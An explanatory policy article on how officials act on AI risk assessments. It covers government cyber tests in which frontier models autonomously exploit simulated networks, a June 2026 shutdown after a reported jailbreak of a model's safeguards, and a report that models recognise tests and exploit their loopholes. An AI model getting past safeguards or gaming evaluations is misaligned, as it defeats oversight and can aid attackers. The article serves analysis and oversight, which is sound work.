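# How policymakers turn AI risk assessments into operational decisions

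## What counts as an AI risk assessment, and what decisions can officials take?

An AI risk assessment is a document or test result that describes what harm an AI system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Scientists, security agencies, government testing institutes and AI companies produce them. An operational decision is a specific action that a named official with the authority to act takes on a particular date, such as restricting a model, buying one or patching a network. Much recent work concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time.

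When an assessment finds that a frontier model can discover software flaws by itself and use them to break into systems, officials still have to decide what to do about it.

### One finding and four officials

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests frontier models and advises ministers. It calls itself the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial.

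In April 2026 AISI published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports its tests of a model from the American company Anthropic. When testers directed the model to attack and gave it access to a network, it found and exploited vulnerabilities (software flaws that an intruder can use) without human help. AISI estimated that the same work would take professionals days. Some tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a target to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on the expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

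Real attacks chain many such steps together, so AISI also built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of its 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulation was an easy target in some respects, because nobody was defending the network and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model could succeed against a well-defended one.

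By 1 December the institute had a result from a harder test. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke through a simulated network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. They succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

An official who can order a company to withdraw a model or delay its release needs to know what a member of the public could get the model to do. The December tests do not settle that, because AISI ran them with the models' cyber safeguards off. She also needs to know whether withdrawal would keep the capability out of circulation. A guest commentator for RUSI, a British defence think tank, doubted that it would, citing OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a system at the Chinese firm 360 Digital Security Group as signs of a class of capability that will probably spread. AISI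 found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been 6 to 10 months. If the more recent lag holds, withdrawing one model would delay the spread by something like half a year. That delay might be worthwhile, but only if somebody uses it to patch vulnerabilities.

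To an official who buys AI for an agency, the same finding is partly a selling point, because a model that finds flaws in other people's software can also find them in the agency's own before an intruder does. Her doubts are about whether the model handles the agency's work reliably, what data it would access, and how fast the vendor fixes problems in its own product, none of which AISI tested.

The person who defends a group of hospital networks has no say over any model. The April result is still useful to him because it applies to a weakly defended system that the attacker can already reach, and he can check whether his own network fits that description. AISI advised organisations to install security updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep full logs. If a scanner runs on software that its maker no longer updates, he must still decide whether to isolate it,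 replace it or accept the risk, and he can't settle that from a test of a frontier model.

A legislator can do none of this directly, but she can create powers and vote money. How fast AI is improving matters more to her than any one model, because a law passed next year will govern models that nobody has tested yet. Improvement has been rapid. According to AISI, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years before the Mythos Preview tests. Proposals for how to respond differ widely. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that US Senator Bernie Sanders wants Congress to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, from the Federation of American Scientists, instead builds its programme on government capacity, meaning people who can evaluate AI systems, interpret technical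 claims and deal credibly with developers.

### The basic terms

AISI ran a capability evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do. Governments sometimes run these evaluations jointly. UK AISI's American counterpart is CAISI, the US government's model-testing centre and a unit of the standards agency NIST. In July 2026 the two released NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The assessment included ExploitBench, in which testers give a model a vulnerability and measure whether it can develop a complete exploit, the code that uses the flaw to break in. CAISI also makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

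A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving dangerous help, such as a classifier that reads requests and blocks the harmful ones. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. An evaluation with the safeguards off shows how much dangerous help the model could give someone who has stolen it or who has a perfect jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the evaluation shows what an ordinary user could get at the time of the test, but a new jailbreak can make that result out of date within a day.

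A threshold is a level of capability or risk, set in advance, at which a stated action is due. AISI attached no action to Mythos Preview's 73% result, so that figure is only a measurement. The US government has a classified threshold for cyber capabilities, which comes from Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. A model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model". The order's measures also include a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to the summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*).

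Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with the tools already available. If a search engine and free hacking software can already get an amateur halfway into a network, only the further progress the model makes possible counts as uplift. AISI's tests on simulated networks don't measure uplift because they include no comparison group of attackers working without the model. Officials have not settled how to measure it. On 24 November 2026, CAISI published a draft guide, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

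### From "AI" to "SI" in US official language

The "SI" in that title stands for "super intelligence", which means AI. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order is Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", as cited in NASA's explainer *What is Super Intelligence?* (Friesen, 2024), which the agency revised in November 2026 as part of changing its own wording. The new term applies to federal agencies' correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes.

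Giella reported that the order defines superintelligence (SI) as whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence. That covers roughly any machine-based system, including a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people set. Elsewhere, the term usually refers to a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the president exempted existing rules, contracts and grants, and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a proper definition for Congress.

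Both terms are in use. Giella found "Super Intelligence" and "AI" on the same State Department page in December, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep using "AI." Anyone looking for American guidance now has to search for both.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Assessments from before the second change still carry the name CAISI.

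### Who writes the assessments, and for whom

The broadest assessments are scientific syntheses, in which researchers pool the published evidence on AI as a whole. The best-known current example is the International AI Safety Report, which an international group of scientists writes for governments.

In a national risk register, a government ranks the emergencies it might face so that departments and emergency services can plan for them. The UK's Cabinet Office publishes the National Risk Register. Security agencies also assess particular threats. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), for instance, has assessed how AI will change the cyber threat up to 2027. It judged that the spread of AI-enabled tools will "highly likely" give a wider range of states and other groups the means to break into networks, and that keeping pace with frontier AI will "almost certainly" be critical to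 resilience for the decade to come. These graded likelihoods are useful, but they apply to a very wide range of actors over several years.

Government tests of models are far narrower, and each covers one model at one moment. In 2026, CAISI tested Kimi K3 as well as the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, according to NIST. The testers work mainly for ministers and agencies, but both institutes also publish findings that network defenders can read.

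A system card is a developer's published account of a model's abilities, risks and safeguards for customers, regulators and outside researchers. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview is an example. The developer knows the model better than anyone but also stands to profit from its release. Governments still pass on developers' findings. For example, *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC, describes the new threat to organisations and cites Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview can identify zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to the software's maker) and build working exploits from them.

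Finally, an agency that plans to use an AI system can assess it in the agency's own setting, for its own managers. According to FAS, outcomes depend on how staff interpret and act on a model's output, so the assessment should cover the model together with the people and procedures around it. In the US, CAISI has agreed to support the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, with evaluations during procurement for USAi, a shared federal AI platform. Buyers may also get help from a newer NIST project. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST would grade models in selected areas on data exclusive to the project.

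### The decisions open to officials

FAS divides risk into threat (who might act, and with what ability), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens if they fail). Officials can take measures against each of the three, and a few other measures that don't directly address any of them.

- Restrict a model or delay its release, as the US government did in June 2026 when it forced a frontier model offline. This works on the threat.
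- Limit who has access, for example by letting vetted security firms use a model before the public can.
- Buy a system or refuse it. A refusal can cover a whole class of vendors: Nextgov/FCW reported in July 2026 that Pete Waterman, who directs FedRAMP, the programme that clears cloud services for federal use, told vendors who are slow to patch to stay out of government.
- Harden systems, which reduces vulnerability. Defenders can use AI for this too. In AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, the institute and NCSC described how it can speed up hardening, the investigation of threats and the response to them.
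- Warn the people at risk. The UK's cyber agency did so in December 2026 with NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which it addressed to all organisations.
- Prepare for an incident, which limits the consequences. The advice in NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* is to have a response plan and to have tested it. Part of the groundwork is still missing. After a workshop with more than 400 participants in May 2026, the agency behind NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed among its remaining tasks an update of its incident guidelines and a clearer division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users.
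- Fund more testing, which leaves the danger where it was and reduces the uncertainty about it.
- Wait.

Waiting counts as a decision because, like the other options, it has downsides. FAS describes a trade-off between acting early on incomplete information and waiting for better evidence while the risks continue to evolve. It suggests that policymakers ask, among other questions, whether they expect the evidence to arrive before it is too late to act.

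One case from the AISI tests gives a rough idea of what waiting for better evidence can involve. In April the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview would get into a well-defended network, and it planned to build harder simulations to find out. An official who waited for them would have got a result on 1 December, nearly eight months later, and it was for different models from a different company, tested with the safeguards off. That wait is also longer than the lag AISI had measured between closed models and the open-weight models that match them, and nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

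How harmful that delay was depends on which decision the official was putting off. The hospital defender gained nothing by waiting, because the updates and access controls that AISI recommended in April were worth having whatever the later tests found. The official who could withdraw a model had a better reason to wait, because a mistaken withdrawal takes a useful tool away from defenders as well as attackers. But she still needed to know what result she was waiting for and what she would do when it came.

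## Why do risk assessments rarely tell officials what to do?

Broad scientific assessments seldom help an official work out which result would change her decision. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) brings together research published before December 2025 on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how to manage it, but makes no specific policy recommendations. It is the second edition in a series that grew out of the AI Safety Summit governments held at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs the series, and more than 100 experts guided this edition.

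### What one finding leaves out

In their summary, Bengio and colleagues report that an AI agent "identified 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software" in a competition. According to their cyber chapter, the figure covers only vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real programs for the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Working by itself, one AI system found 77% of the planted vulnerabilities and some unintentional ones. The organisers could calculate a percentage because they knew how many flaws they had planted. Nobody knows how many flaws a hospital's software contains, so nobody can say what share of them an AI would find.

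Suppose the head of cybersecurity for a national health service reads the finding and wants to know whether to spend $20 million this year on emergency patching in hospitals.

She needs the probability that attackers will use AI to seriously damage her hospitals this year. The 77% is a test score, which is a poor guide to real attacks. Another AI system placed in the top 3% in a hacking contest for high-school students, then failed to solve a single challenge in a professional one. Evidence from real attacks is closer to what she needs. One AI company reported in November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion. In industry figures that Bengio and colleagues collected, ransomware (which locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and other destructive attacks rose by 87%. But they judge that AI played a limited part in that rise. They can't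 say how far AI has changed the number of attacks, because better detection would also push the count up, so the figures show her a trend but don't give her the probability.

She also needs to know what attackers could do already. The AI systems in the contest could use conventional security tools, so she can't tell from the 77% how much the AI added. Researchers studying biological weapons have measured this more directly by comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Early studies found little or no effect, though their samples were small. A more recent one found that models without safeguards helped substantially. But researchers often have to use harmless stand-ins for the real task, such as culturing low-risk bacteria, because testing weapon-making itself might break national security law or the Biological Weapons Convention.

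The cyber chapter sets no threshold for action. If an AI system finds 77% of planted flaws today and 90% next year, a health service cannot tell from the chapter which figure should prompt it to act. Some AI companies have written their own thresholds for biological weapons. In 2025, several of these companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons.

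The health official has to choose between patching, isolating old scanners and buying better monitoring, but the cyber chapter also has no estimate of how much damage any of these would prevent or what it would cost. Most of the safeguards in the chapter are ones that AI companies would apply, such as closing the accounts of known attackers and using classifiers to catch requests for malware. Attackers can avoid both by running an open-weight model on their own machines.

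It is also unclear who should act. Bengio and colleagues write that "policymakers" must encourage fast responses to attacks, support open research where it helps defenders, and limit the spread of offensive tools. Few officials can do all of that, since a minister who can restrict a model, for example, probably isn't in charge of patching hospitals' software.

Finally, she has no deadline. The evidence was at least two months old when the report came out in February 2026, and part of it was soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks. By April, Mythos Preview had sometimes completed one from start to finish in AISI's tests. Open-weight models may catch up within months, so a patching plan that waits for the next budget year may start too late.

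### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to governments. The choice is hard because of what they call the "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious risks.

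In cybersecurity, both restricting AI models and waiting for more evidence can do harm. Companies that make their models refuse most questions about hacking also hinder defenders, who have to find the same flaws attackers do to fix them. But if governments do nothing until somebody documents a fully automated attack, that attack will already have had victims.

An official who waits a year for better evidence may end up with more data but no less uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues found that pre-release safety tests have become less reliable because models more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. Reports of real attacks also rarely make clear whether AI made the difference.

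To make the dilemma easier to handle, Bengio and colleagues list the evidence gaps for each risk. They also include expert forecasts and four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, from stagnation to acceleration. These help officials imagine what might happen, but to make a decision, they still have to weigh the consequences of a needless measure against those of a late one.

### A simple decision rule

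Ordinary cost-benefit reasoning gives a rule for this. Act if

p × L × e > C

where p is the probability of the harm over some period, L is the loss if it happens, e is the share of that loss that the measure would prevent, and C is what the measure costs. The left-hand side is the loss that the measure averts on average.

The health official could apply the rule as follows, using invented figures. A major AI-assisted attack on hospitals would cost $10 billion. Emergency patching would cost $20 million and prevent 30% of that loss, or $3 billion. Patching pays for itself if the probability of an attack, p, is above $20 million divided by $3 billion, which is about 0.67%, or one in 150.

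If an official's advisers tell her that the probability is "between 0.1% and 2%", she still can't tell whether to act, because the break-even point lies inside that range. Acting would be better than doing nothing at one end of the range and worse at the other.

| | If the true probability is 0.1% | If the true probability is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss averted by patching | $3 million | $60 million |
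| Cost of patching | $20 million | $20 million |
| Net result | −$17 million | +$40 million |

If she considers both ends equally likely, patching gains her $11.5 million on average (half of $40 million minus half of $17 million), so she should go ahead. Patching remains the better choice as long as she gives the 2% figure more than about a 30% chance of being right.

She could do better with a test that revealed the true probability. If it was 2%, she would patch and gain $40 million, and if it was 0.1%, she would keep her money. Her average result would rise from $11.5 million to $20 million, so the test is worth up to $8.5 million to her. All of that value comes from the half of cases in which she would otherwise have lost $17 million by patching.

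Few real tests are that good. A test that gave the right answer 80% of the time would be worth only $2.8 million. If it were right about 70% of the time or less, it would be worth nothing, because she should patch even after a reassuring result.

A test is also worth less the longer it takes. Suppose an attack is equally likely at any point in the year, and a patch helps only once it is in place. If a perfect test takes three months, she loses a quarter of the year's protection while she waits. Waiting is still better than patching immediately, but only by $1 million. If the test takes more than about three and a half months, she should patch now. AISI's harder test came nearly eight months after its first.

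### Where the rule fails

The rule works well for stolen laptops and burst pipes, because an organisation has records of how often they happen. Many AI risks have no such records. The equal odds in the example were chosen to make the sums easy, and different odds could change the answer. Attackers also adapt. If large hospitals patch their systems, attackers may turn to small clinics, and if one model blocks them, they may switch to another. A safety measure then prevents less than its designers expected.

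An official can choose without probabilities by comparing the worst mistakes. If she patches and the risk was low, she has wasted $17 million. If she doesn't patch and the risk was high, she has missed out on $40 million. She avoids the bigger mistake by patching. But the result depends heavily on which scenarios are on the list. Adding one with a 10% chance of attack would raise the cost of not patching to $280 million, and anyone who wants a measure to go ahead can think of a frightening scenario to add.

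When the possible loss is catastrophic, the problem is instead that almost any measure passes the test. If the possible loss is $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the same $20 million measure is worth taking at a probability of 1 in 150,000. For an event that has never happened, nobody can reliably tell odds of 1 in 100,000 from odds of 1 in a million, so the decision rests on a guess. Opposite measures can both pass, such as withholding a model to keep it from attackers and releasing it widely to help defenders. Averages also matter less when a government may not survive the disaster, because it couldn't make up for the loss later as it could for a wasted $17 million.

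The rule also treats costs and losses as if one person bore them all. Suppose the health service would bear only 5% of the $10 billion loss, while patients, insurers and other businesses bore the rest. At a probability of 2%, patching averts $60 million of losses for the country but only $3 million for the health service, which has to pay the full $20 million. A manager who looked only at her own budget would refuse to patch, and the country would be worse off. Restricting a model raises a similar problem, because its users know what they have lost, while the people protected by the restriction will never know that it helped them. How to weigh one group's losses against another's is a political question that the formula can't settle.

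### Do officials use evidence when they get it?

Better figures only help if officials act on them. Economists have tested whether they do, though mostly with policies much simpler than AI.

Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021), in *How Research Affects Policy*, ran two experiments with Brazil's National Confederation of Municipalities. The larger one took place at a 2016 convention for mayors about to start a term. The researchers randomly invited 881 of 1,818 mayors to a 45-minute session about letters that remind people to pay their taxes. An instructor presented studies of how well the letters worked, showed an example and explained which wording was effective. The mayors also got a printed summary. Of those invited, 37.9% attended.

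Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers phoned the municipalities without knowing which mayors the researchers had invited. Attending the session had raised the chance that a municipality sent reminder letters by about 10 percentage points, and 32% of the control group sent them. Staff in the mayors' tax departments also had more accurate beliefs about how well the letters work, so the information had spread.

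This is encouraging, but the estimate is uncertain. The 10 points are the effect of attending, with a standard error of 5.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 20 points. Averaged over everyone the researchers invited, most of whom didn't attend, the effect is about 4 points. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a recommendation without evidence would have worked just as well.

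The mayors had a much easier decision than the health official. The measure was cheap, they learned how much it would achieve, and they had both an example to copy and the authority to go ahead. Officials reading AI risk assessments seldom have any of these advantages, so the Brazilian result probably applies more to advice such as "install these updates" than to decisions about whether to restrict a model.

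In the other experiment, 764 officials from 579 municipalities estimated how much an early childhood programme would raise children's test scores. They could then bid for the results of a real study, using lottery tickets for a trip to the United States. On average, they were willing to pay the equivalent of about $36. After seeing a result, they moved their estimates roughly a third of the way towards it, although about a quarter didn't change theirs.

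The officials gave more weight to larger studies, but apparently not enough. A study from Colombia was about 11 times the size of one from Jamaica. By the researchers' rough calculation, an ideally rational reader would have given the Colombian study about 11 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to her earlier opinion. The officials gave it only 1.8 times as much.

*How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank in which participants paid little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain an estimate is. Policymakers initially expected more from development programmes than researchers did, and were more certain of their expectations, despite reporting that they knew less about the programmes. Participants also changed their minds more in response to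 good news than to bad. Hjort and colleagues found no sign of this bias in Brazil, so it may depend on the officials or on the programme.

Ignoring uncertainty could do more harm with AI than with preschools, because the ranges are so wide. An official who hears "between 0.1% and 2%" and remembers "about 1%" would still correctly choose to patch in the example above, but she would see no reason to pay for a test that might be worth $8.5 million. Small samples can also mislead her. Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts on AISI's simulated network, which she might read as a 30% success rate, but that result is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

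It is less clear whether the bias towards good news also applies to AI risk assessments. People who run a preschool programme have reason to welcome evidence that it works, but evidence that a model can break into networks is bad news for most officials, except perhaps those seeking a larger security budget.

Officials don't always act even on evidence they produced themselves. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) follows up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran with a national "nudge unit", a team that tests small changes in how governments communicate with the public. The cities adopted the changes in only 27% of cases. The trials took place in 2015–2019, according to a policy brief on the study (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024), so the cities had years to act on most of them.

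The strength of the evidence made little difference to what cities adopted. In *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, Collins reports that cities adopted 25% of the versions that seemed to make things worse, 25% of those with a positive but inconclusive result, and 30% of those with a clearly positive one. Adoption rose with the size of the effect, from 17% in the bottom third to 38% in the top third, but that difference could be due to chance.

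The best predictor of whether a city kept a change after the trial was whether it altered a letter or message the city already sent, with new messages less likely to be kept. New letters cost money, but in an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2022) found the same pattern for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. They concluded that the main obstacle was organisational inertia. The experts and practitioners they surveyed had expected cities to act on the evidence more often.

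The cities didn't choose at random between changing an old message and creating a new one, so something other than inertia could explain part of the difference. If inertia is the main cause, though, an agency would probably be more likely to act on an AI risk warning that fits into something it already does, such as monthly patching or a standard supplier questionnaire, than on one that has stronger evidence but requires a new committee and budget line.

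One experiment did concern AI. In late 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and others only described the organisation. The researchers measured engagement by counting clicks on a fact sheet or story, webinar sign-ups and webinar attendance, according to an extract from their account on The Living Library. Compared with the plain description, expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories by 34%.

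LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) also reports that legislatures with more staff and resources engaged much more, and that legislators were more likely to engage if their state had not yet passed a law on AI. The experiment is useful for anyone who wants a legislator's attention, but it measured clicks rather than decisions. A story may get as many clicks as a set of figures, but a legislator will still need the figures when voting on a budget.

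### Reports that states commission for themselves

Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, checked whether assessments are more practical when they come from committees that work for US state governments. They found that 31 states had set up AI committees and that 18 of these had published a report. They scored how thoroughly each report discussed the benefits and risks of AI in nine areas, such as health and education, and compared the risks with those in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

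The committees wrote more about benefits than about risks. Their reports earned 83% of the possible points for benefits in government services and 58% for risks. They discussed benefits in agriculture but no risks. Industry had a lot of influence on at least some of the committees. Of the 35 outside participants who informed New Jersey's report, 19 came from companies and 11 from universities.

The committees shared some of the researchers' concerns. Misinformation came up in 44% of the state reports and 46% of the research documents, and the committees were much more likely than the researchers to mention that AI works less well for some groups of people. But cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm were covered in 57% of the research documents and only about three of the 18 state reports. (The paper gives both 16% and 13% for the state reports, and only 16% fits a whole number of reports.) The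 risk that an AI system might pursue goals that conflict with human ones appeared in 48% of the research documents and none of the state reports.

Many of the recommendations were vague. Georgia's committee urged the legislature to keep monitoring and updating state law, without saying which laws or how. Another committee told its state to "enact legal protections against misuse of AI". Connecticut's recommended a permanent advisory committee. The recommendations were vague partly because committees used terms like "high-risk" without explaining them, and some never defined AI itself. Colorado's committee, however, asked for a clearer definition of the "consequential decisions" that its state's law covers.

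The comparison of risks is a little unfair to the states, as Migineishvili and colleagues partly acknowledge. The research documents in the repository were written to catalogue risks, whereas the committees also had to consider jobs, schools and public services. States have little power over weapons programmes, so they may reasonably leave those to the federal government. Nearly all the reports also date from 2023 to 2025, before AI systems achieved their strongest results in hacking tests.

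The vagueness is harder to excuse because these committees worked for governors and legislatures that could have acted on their advice. A few committees made definite proposals, including Texas's, which wanted to require risk assessments for high-risk AI. But an official who received Georgia's advice would first have had to work out what it meant.

### The case for leaving decisions out

The proper role of a broad assessment may be to establish what is known and which problems deserve attention, leaving governments to decide what to do about them.

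The international report, for example, has an advisory panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The published list includes China, India, Saudi Arabia and Ukraine, but not the United States. These experts can agree that an AI system found 77% of the planted flaws in a contest, but their governments would be unlikely to agree on a response, and some might abandon a report that recommended one. The right measure also differs between countries, because patching achieves more where hospitals run older software. As the decision rule shows, any decision also involves a judgement about whose losses count, and voters may not want to leave that judgement to scientists.

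Setting an agenda can also have practical effects, even if they are hard to measure. Hjort and colleagues note that their experiments don't capture the slower ways in which research influences policy, such as changing how people think or informing citizens. Migineishvili and colleagues cite earlier research showing that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees may not have caused the laws, since a state that cares about AI is more likely to have both.

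This is a good argument against putting recommendations in a broad assessment, but it doesn't justify leaving out the figures a decision requires. Scientists can estimate how many attacks a safeguard would stop without telling anyone to adopt it. They can also give a range for a probability and say what kind of test would narrow it. An official could then add her own costs and judge who should bear them. For the 77% finding, a good start would be to rerun the same contest with the conventional security tools alone, to show how much the AI had added.

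## What happened when the US government forced a model offline in June 2026?

In June 2026, the US government forced two Anthropic models offline roughly a day after another company warned officials about one of them. The warning was much more specific than the findings in the international report, because it concerned a weakness in one model's safeguards that one company could fix. But officials still had to judge how much harm the weakness could do, and Anthropic disagreed with their judgment.

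### From release to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was available to the public. If a user asked it for help with hacking, a classifier was supposed to block the request and pass it to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

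Sources on Anthropic's side say that the government knew the release was coming. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic says that the company had notified officials several times and that they didn't object. In Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a person close to the company says that the government had also helped test Fable and approved its release.

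Officials already distrusted Anthropic. In March, the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic and the administration then fell out over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the administration had approved. One was a South Korean telecoms firm that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Even before Fable came out, the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls, so some officials had a response in mind before they heard about any flaw.

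Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable's safeguards within days of its release, and Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He did so that day, adding that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. Axios reported that at least five other companies had also called senior officials by Friday morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it was unclear whether Amazon had run its tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

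The White House asked the NSA to help review the flaw. According to WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the agency replied that it was possible to remove Fable's guardrails.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic says that at 1 p.m. in Washington they gave it 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The letter required Anthropic, "until further notice", to have a licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans.

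### How dangerous was the flaw?

David Sacks, an adviser to the administration and formerly its AI czar, gave the government's version the next day. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents it alongside Anthropic's. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had shown that users could get past Fable's guardrails and obtain the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak* (Tom's Hardware) reports that, according to Sacks, the administration then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the restriction once Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

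Anthropic gave its side in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company said it had reviewed a demonstration in which Fable identified a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any bypass. Before the release, the US government, UK AISI and others had spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. Anthropic suspected that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, companies would have to stop releasing frontier models.

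Anthropic later wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tested could also write the exploit code. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) points out that security teams often use such code, called a proof of concept, to understand and fix flaws.

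Many outside experts sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic showed it to her. *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* (Ma, 2026) quotes her as saying that it demonstrated "capabilities defenders need". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that more than a hundred security and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the government in an open letter to lift the ban. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws, but "not uniquely good".

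Anthropic partly disagrees with the executives on that. It says Mythos 5 is better at this work than any other model, but that the bypass never unlocked those abilities. The earlier Mythos Preview was also well ahead of the next best model in AISI's April tests. If the executives were right, the shutdown would have protected almost nobody, however serious the bypass was. If Anthropic was right about Mythos, the danger depended on how much of the model's ability the bypass unlocked.

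Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the work in Amazon's report gave users no uplift. But a task that every model can do is too easy to show whether Fable could do things that other models can't once its safeguards were bypassed. Testing that would require trying the bypass on tasks that only Mythos can do. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no unique Mythos-level capabilities, but gave no results from such a test. Officials haven't explained publicly why they thought otherwise.

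By the decision rule in the previous section, taking Fable offline wasn't justified if attackers could get the same help from GPT-5.5, however likely an attack was. If the bypass gave them Mythos-level help, the shutdown might have prevented a good deal of harm, at least until open-weight models caught up.

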